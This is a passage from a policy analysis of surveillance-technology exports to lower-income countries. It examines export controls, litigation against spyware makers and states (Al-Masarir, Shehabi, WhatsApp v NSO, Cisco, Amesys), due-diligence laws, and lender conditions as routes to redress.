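The case for export controls is stronger for spyware and interception tools than for cameras. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies in 31 countries that make spyware and other cyber-surveillance tools, and found that 51 percent of the companies were in Europe. Sixty-eight percent are in the 43 countries whose governments have promised to use export controls to prevent human rights abuses. If those governments all refused the same buyers, the buyers would lose many of their potential suppliers. However, the number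 of companies doesn't measure their sales or the quality of their products, and the remaining 32 percent could expand.

China accounts for only about 15 percent of the AI surveillance deals that Beraja and colleagues found, so democracies could restrict many sales by their own companies before China became the only obstacle. A government may also have good reason, on grounds of responsibility, to stop its own companies from helping to jail journalists, even if it expects a Chinese company to take the contract and the number of arrests doesn't fall.

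The opposite risk is that a worse supplier replaces the one blocked by export controls. A European supplier might accept conditions, answer questions from its parliament or cut off an abusive customer. Controls that leave only suppliers like Geedge, which has shared foreign internet users' data with a Chinese state laboratory, could make people in poorer countries less safe. This is a reason to attach enforceable conditions to some sales of policing equipment, but a poor one for approving spyware for a government that already uses it against journalists.

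### Controls and lawful policing

Police in poorer states also have to catch murderers and kidnappers, often with fewer good tools. Refusing equipment to every poor country with weak courts would harm the victims of those crimes. Jili's complaint that Western warnings sound hypocritical applies here too. Some participants in the Pall Mall talks objected that Britain and France were trying to restrict other governments' access while promoting their own spyware industries.

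Israel's reported list of 37 approved countries included only one lower-income country, India, and nearly all the others were rich. Ghana, Senegal and Malawi, all democracies at the time, were not on it. Investigators later found signs of Pegasus attacks on journalists in India. Approving whole countries thus excluded some democracies with little or no record of abusing spyware, while keeping a large buyer that did have one.

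Licensing officials could let a police force buy software for examining phones seized under a court order, on condition that the force keeps logs and lets an independent body inspect them, while refusing spyware that works remotely and in secret. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) note in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* that a lack of guidance and the complexity of enforcement limit what controls can do. Smaller exporting countries may struggle to make these distinctions, and a buyer without an independent court or regulator would have nobody to inspect the logs.

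## Courts, company duties and the buyers' own laws

Licensing officials can act only before a sale, so someone a government has already targeted with a tool needs a court. Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist who has lived in England since 2003, is the first government critic to win a judgment in Britain against a foreign state for spyware. It took him more than six years, even with specialist lawyers and well-known researchers on his side, and almost every stage would have been harder for someone in a lower-income country.

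### One victim's path to a judgment

Al-Masarir had help finding the spyware. Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying* reports that its researchers discovered in 2018 that a Saudi operator known as KINGDOM was targeting dissidents abroad. Al-Masarir had received messages containing the operator's links. By contrast, a person identified by a street camera has no infected phone for researchers to examine. If police arrest her after a face match, she may not learn of the match unless they tell her or a court orders them to.

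Al-Masarir then had to prove who was responsible for the hacking. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to state bodies, but that wasn't enough to identify which state had used it. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab gave expert evidence, and in 2022 a judge found it likely that Saudi Arabia had carried out the hacking and that it was behind a physical attack on Al-Masarir in London.

English courts could hear the case because Al-Masarir and his phones were in England. States are normally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts, but Britain's State Immunity Act makes an exception for death, personal injury or property damage caused by an act in the United Kingdom. The judge ruled that the exception applied.

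Saudi Arabia won permission to appeal, but its appeal lapsed when it failed to provide security for the legal costs. According to the High Court of Justice's *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), the kingdom has ignored the case since December 2023 and has not paid two costs orders totalling £330,000. In January 2026 the court awarded Al-Masarir £3,025,662.83 in damages, according to his lawyers, Leigh Day (2026). The judge expected that Al-Masarir would have to pursue the money outside England and Wales.

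More than £2.5 million of the award was for lost earnings, because depression had ended his career on YouTube. He received about £100,000 for the psychiatric injury. An exile with the same injury who earned a cleaner's wages would therefore receive far less.

### Where does a remote hack take place?

The UK Supreme Court settled the immunity question in July 2026, in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, say that Bahrain put FinFisher's spyware on their computers from 2011. Three judges held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, even if the hacker is abroad. They compared it to an explosion caused by a drone flown from another country.

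Lord Leggatt, one of two dissenting judges, argued that an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, and only the effects occur in Britain. He found no example of a state denying immunity when the agent was abroad, and concluded that the majority had put Britain in breach of international law.

The court assumed the allegations were true only to decide the immunity question, so the dissidents must still prove them at trial. The immunity dispute alone took six years. In *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026) expect later cases to move faster. They list several that are pending, including one against Rwanda by Faustin Rukundo, an opposition figure who lives in Britain. But a claimant must still show injury or property damage, and the exposure of private messages is not enough.

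American courts reached the opposite result in a case against a low-income country. An Ethiopian-born US citizen sued Ethiopia in 2014 under the name Kidane. He had opened an infected email attachment at home in Maryland, and FinFisher's spyware then recorded his Skype calls for months and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ethiopia was immune because the exception to immunity in American law covers only wrongs committed entirely in the United States. Ethiopia's agents had planned the spying and sent the spyware from abroad.

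The British approach seems better suited to spyware, since the American rule lets a government keep its immunity by leaving its agents at home. But both rules concern people who have left the country. If Ethiopia hacks a journalist in Addis Ababa using agents who are also in Ethiopia, neither rule would let the journalist sue the government in London or Washington.

### Suing the supplier

Suing the company that made the tool avoids part of this problem, because a private company cannot claim its customers' immunity. NSO tried to, but an appeals court rejected its argument in 2021 and the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in January 2023, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*.

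That allowed WhatsApp's lawsuit to continue. WhatsApp alleged that NSO had broken American computer-crime law and WhatsApp's terms of service by using the app to attack about 1,400 people in 2019, and Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that it had. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, according to CyberInsider, and $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October, Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users but cut the punitive damages to $4 million, about nine times the compensation, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reported.

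The reduced sum is small for NSO, whose Mexican government customers alone had spent about 18 times as much on its products. The injunction is a bigger threat to the company, which had warned that such an order could put it out of business. NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the damages and the injunction. Lawyers were still filing arguments in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

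Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying that a WhatsApp investigator had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton refused the request in October for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it also feared exposing security information. Courts could let an independent expert examine such evidence in private, though NSO would object if it could not challenge the findings.

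WhatsApp had advantages that most victims lack. The attack ran through its own servers, it could afford years of litigation, and American law expressly lets victims of hacking sue. The damages go to the company rather than to its users in India and Mexico who were spied on.

Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, have had less success against NSO. They found that El Faro employees' phones were infected with Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, when El Salvador was a lower-middle-income country. A California judge dismissed their case in 2024, saying it belonged in another country's courts, but an appeals court told him to reconsider. He dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, and the journalists plan to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

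Hacking laws are also little help against cameras or internet filters. A government that installs them on its own streets or networks isn't breaking into anyone's phone, and its actions may be legal under its own law. The victim has to argue that the supplier knowingly helped with a later abuse, such as torture.

Falun Gong members sued Cisco under two American laws, alleging that the company had built technology that let Chinese police identify and arrest them. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets US courts hear foreigners' claims over certain violations of international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue a person who "subjects" somebody to torture.

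They lost on both in June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Six justices held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the older law, because that power belongs to Congress and such cases can disrupt foreign policy. Without a right to sue over the abuses, there could be no right to sue a company for assisting in them. The court also held that the torture law does not cover people who only help a torturer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was the only one to disagree on that point.

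The ruling does not settle whether Cisco did what the Falun Gong members allege, because the case never reached trial. It will still affect other suppliers. *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, notes that companies sometimes paid millions to settle such claims and may now pay less. Congress could restore the claims by adding liability for assistance to either law.

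### The French investigations

In France, victims can join a criminal case as civil parties, and an investigating judge gathers the evidence. Victims therefore avoid much of the work that Al-Masarir's experts had to do, but the process can be very slow.

The investigation into Amesys concerns a 2007 contract to supply surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, accusing the company of complicity in torture. Prosecutors saw too little evidence to investigate, but a judge went ahead in 2012, and six Libyan victims later joined the case. In 2016 dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services emerged, reportedly showing that officials had used the equipment to track, arrest and torture opponents. Judges placed the company and two executives under formal investigation in 2021, and an appeals court upheld that decision in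 2022. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, last updated in April 2025, lists the appointment of a technical expert but no trial.

The groups filed another complaint in 2017 over sales to Egypt by Nexa Technologies. FIDH, one of the groups, describes Nexa as the renamed Amesys. An appeals court in Paris threw out the charges against Nexa and its managers in December 2022 but let the investigation continue, according to VOA's *Spyware Charges Against French Company Dropped*.

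The Libyan documents became available only because the government fell. A security service whose government is still in power has good reason to withhold its files from a French judge, so the Egyptian case is harder to prove.

The table shows where the people in these cases were when governments targeted them.

| Case | Where the targets lived | Income class then | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
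| Falun Gong members against Cisco | Mostly China | Lower-middle | Lost in the Supreme Court |
| El Faro journalists against NSO | El Salvador | Lower-middle | Dismissed; appeal planned |
| Complaint against Nexa | Egypt | Lower-middle | Charges quashed in 2022; no trial known |
| Libyans against Amesys | Libya | Upper-middle | No trial known |
| Kidane against Ethiopia | United States | High | Lost in 2017 |
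| Al-Masarir against Saudi Arabia | Britain | High | Won; may have to collect abroad |
| Shehabi and Mohammed against Bahrain | Britain | High | May go to trial |
| WhatsApp against NSO | Many countries | Mixed | Company won; NSO is appealing |

People targeted while living in lower-income countries brought only two of these eight cases, and American courts have rejected both. Human rights groups brought the Egyptian complaint. The eight are the leading cases rather than a complete count, but the pattern fits the legal rules, which favour people who have reached a rich country.

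### Must a company check what its customers do?

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover how buyers use a company's products. Under them, a company should look for harm that it causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through its products. It should help provide a remedy if it has contributed to the harm, but if it is only linked to the harm, it should use its influence over the customer and need not compensate anyone.

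Surveillance suppliers often dispute whether they contributed to an abuse or were only linked to it. A camera maker whose products reached the police through a reseller would probably only be linked. Huawei would have contributed if its technicians helped Zambian police track bloggers, as the ruling party's own Facebook post suggested.

Nobody can enforce the principles directly. The closest substitute is a network of government offices that hear complaints under similar OECD guidelines. In 2015 the British office found that FinFisher's maker, Gamma, lacked the human rights policies and checks the guidelines require. It could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, and it had no power to fine the company or compensate the victims.

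The EU's 2024 due-diligence directive is binding. It requires companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and among businesses that transport, store or distribute their products for them, but not to examine what the final customer does with the product, which is where surveillance technology does its harm. The directive also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export.

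EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to narrow the directive further. It will cover only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million, and companies will not have to comply until July 2029. Lawmakers also dropped the EU-wide rule on when victims could sue. National regulators will enforce the remaining rules with fines. The changes matter less for surveillance than they seem to, because the original version already left out customers' conduct, and most spyware companies were too small for it to cover.

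French law has achieved more. Since 2017 it has required the largest companies to publish a plan for preventing human rights abuses, and courts can order a company to improve an inadequate plan. In 2022 two Kenyan organisations and the French group Data Rights sued Idemia (formerly OT-Morpho) under this law over equipment it had supplied for Kenya's biometric identity scheme. The company settled in 2023 and agreed to strengthen its plan. The case shows that people in a lower-income country can use a due-diligence law in the supplier's country, but the French law exempts the smaller companies that make most spyware.

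### What courts in buying countries have stopped

The two Kenyan groups in the Idemia settlement, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission, had already challenged the identity scheme at home, going to court in early 2019. By January 2020, Kenya's High Court had barred the government from collecting DNA and location data and told it not to proceed without proper rules. In October 2021 the court ruled that the launch of the new identity cards was illegal because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The Libyans in the Amesys case, by comparison, have waited more than a decade for a French trial.

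The government later introduced a replacement scheme, so the rulings did not end biometric registration. They did make officials justify it in public.

Kenyans could challenge the scheme early because the government had to announce it and ask people to come and give their fingerprints. A government can install a camera network or an internet filter without the public's cooperation, and a non-disclosure clause can keep auditors from seeing the contract, as in Mauritius. The equipment may have been running for years before anyone knows enough to sue.

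Courts have also limited which records the state can hold, and therefore which records a safe city system can search. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Mauritius allowed the state to take fingerprints for identity cards but ruled that it could not lawfully keep them in a central database.

Security agencies are harder to restrain. In 2024 the Islamabad High Court found that Pakistan's phone companies had installed a system that could intercept the calls and data of about 4 million customers at once, apparently without legal authority. Amnesty International later traced the technology to the German company Utimaco. The court told the phone companies to stop giving the agencies access. Within weeks the government formally authorised its main intelligence agency to intercept calls, and in August Pakistan's Supreme Court suspended the lower court's orders.

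India's Supreme Court appointed experts in 2021 to examine phones for Pegasus spyware. They found malicious software on five of 29 phones but could not say whether it was Pegasus, and the court noted that the government had not cooperated. India has since passed a data-protection law that lets the central government exempt any state agency on security grounds. Kenya's data-protection law also has an exemption for national security. Laws with these exemptions can protect people from careless handling of their data by a bank or phone company while placing almost no limits on the police.

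### What the African study recommends

Roberts, Wakabi and their colleagues found that all 11 African countries they studied "currently fail to provide adequate mechanisms" for redress after surveillance errors or abuse. ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, quotes the finding. None of the governments assessed the human rights risks before installing the systems, according to CMS.

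Kenya is one of the 11 despite the High Court's rulings, which stopped a programme but did not compensate anyone it had harmed. If police wrongly arrest someone after a face match, that person needs a body that can obtain the search record, correct the error and order compensation. Few people can afford to bring a constitutional case over one arrest.

In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wakabi calls for new laws, human rights assessments, open procurement and safeguards on finance. The table lists who could plausibly enforce each proposal and how the proposal would most likely fail.

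| Proposal | Who could enforce it | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess human rights risks before buying | Data-protection authority, backed by courts | Government claims a security exemption |
| Publish contracts and prices | Auditor-general and parliament | Supplier insists on secrecy |
| Restrict facial recognition searches | Judges who approve searches; a police complaints body | Police search without asking |
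| Attach safeguards to loans and aid | The lender or donor | Government borrows elsewhere |

A police force is likely to obey a rule on facial recognition only if the software records every search and the complaints body can read those records. Even then, whoever controls the software can remove the check, as the consultant in Mali did. If a court or regulator held a copy of the log that the police could not alter, removing the check would be harder to hide.

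Jili warns that new laws can also make things worse, because governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance and criminalise ordinary people. Pakistan's example supports this warning. In 2024, after a court found no legal authority for surveillance, the government issued one. A law that requires a judge's approval for each search limits the police more than one that only lists the agencies allowed to search.

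### Conditions on loans and aid

Lenders can withhold money before a system is finished, a power that courts and regulators in buying countries often lack. The World Bank and two European lenders reportedly made part of the funding for Nigeria's $430 million digital identity programme conditional on a data-protection law. Nigeria passed one in 2023, though the law exempts policing and national security from many of its duties.

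A lender to a safe city project could release the money for the control room only after the government had published rules for searches. It could tie later maintenance payments to a yearly inspection by an independent body. The lender would have to stage the payments because it loses most of its influence once it has paid out the whole loan.

No published loan from a Chinese state bank, the usual lender for these projects, is conditional on how the police use the equipment. Uganda asked Standard Chartered for a loan to pay for cameras. British regulators would be the natural enforcers for that bank, but British law does not require banks to check how a foreign police force uses the equipment they finance. In March 2026, the day after the African study appeared, Guinea signed a new $56 million surveillance agreement, ADF reports.

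Western donors have sometimes paid for surveillance. Privacy International found that an EU fund for Africa, set up to reduce migration, had budgeted for drones and phone-interception equipment in Niger, a low-income country. In 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, concluded that the Commission had not done enough to assess the human rights risks of such projects. The Ombudsman recommended assessing each project beforehand but cannot compel the Commission to do so. The European Parliament, which helps set the EU's budget, could refuse to fund equipment that nobody has assessed.

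Donors could also help victims with the first obstacle that Al-Masarir faced. Few journalists in Niamey or Kampala can get an Android phone examined for spyware close to home. A regional laboratory whose experts could testify in local courts would cost far less than a camera network, and donors could fund it without the police's agreement.
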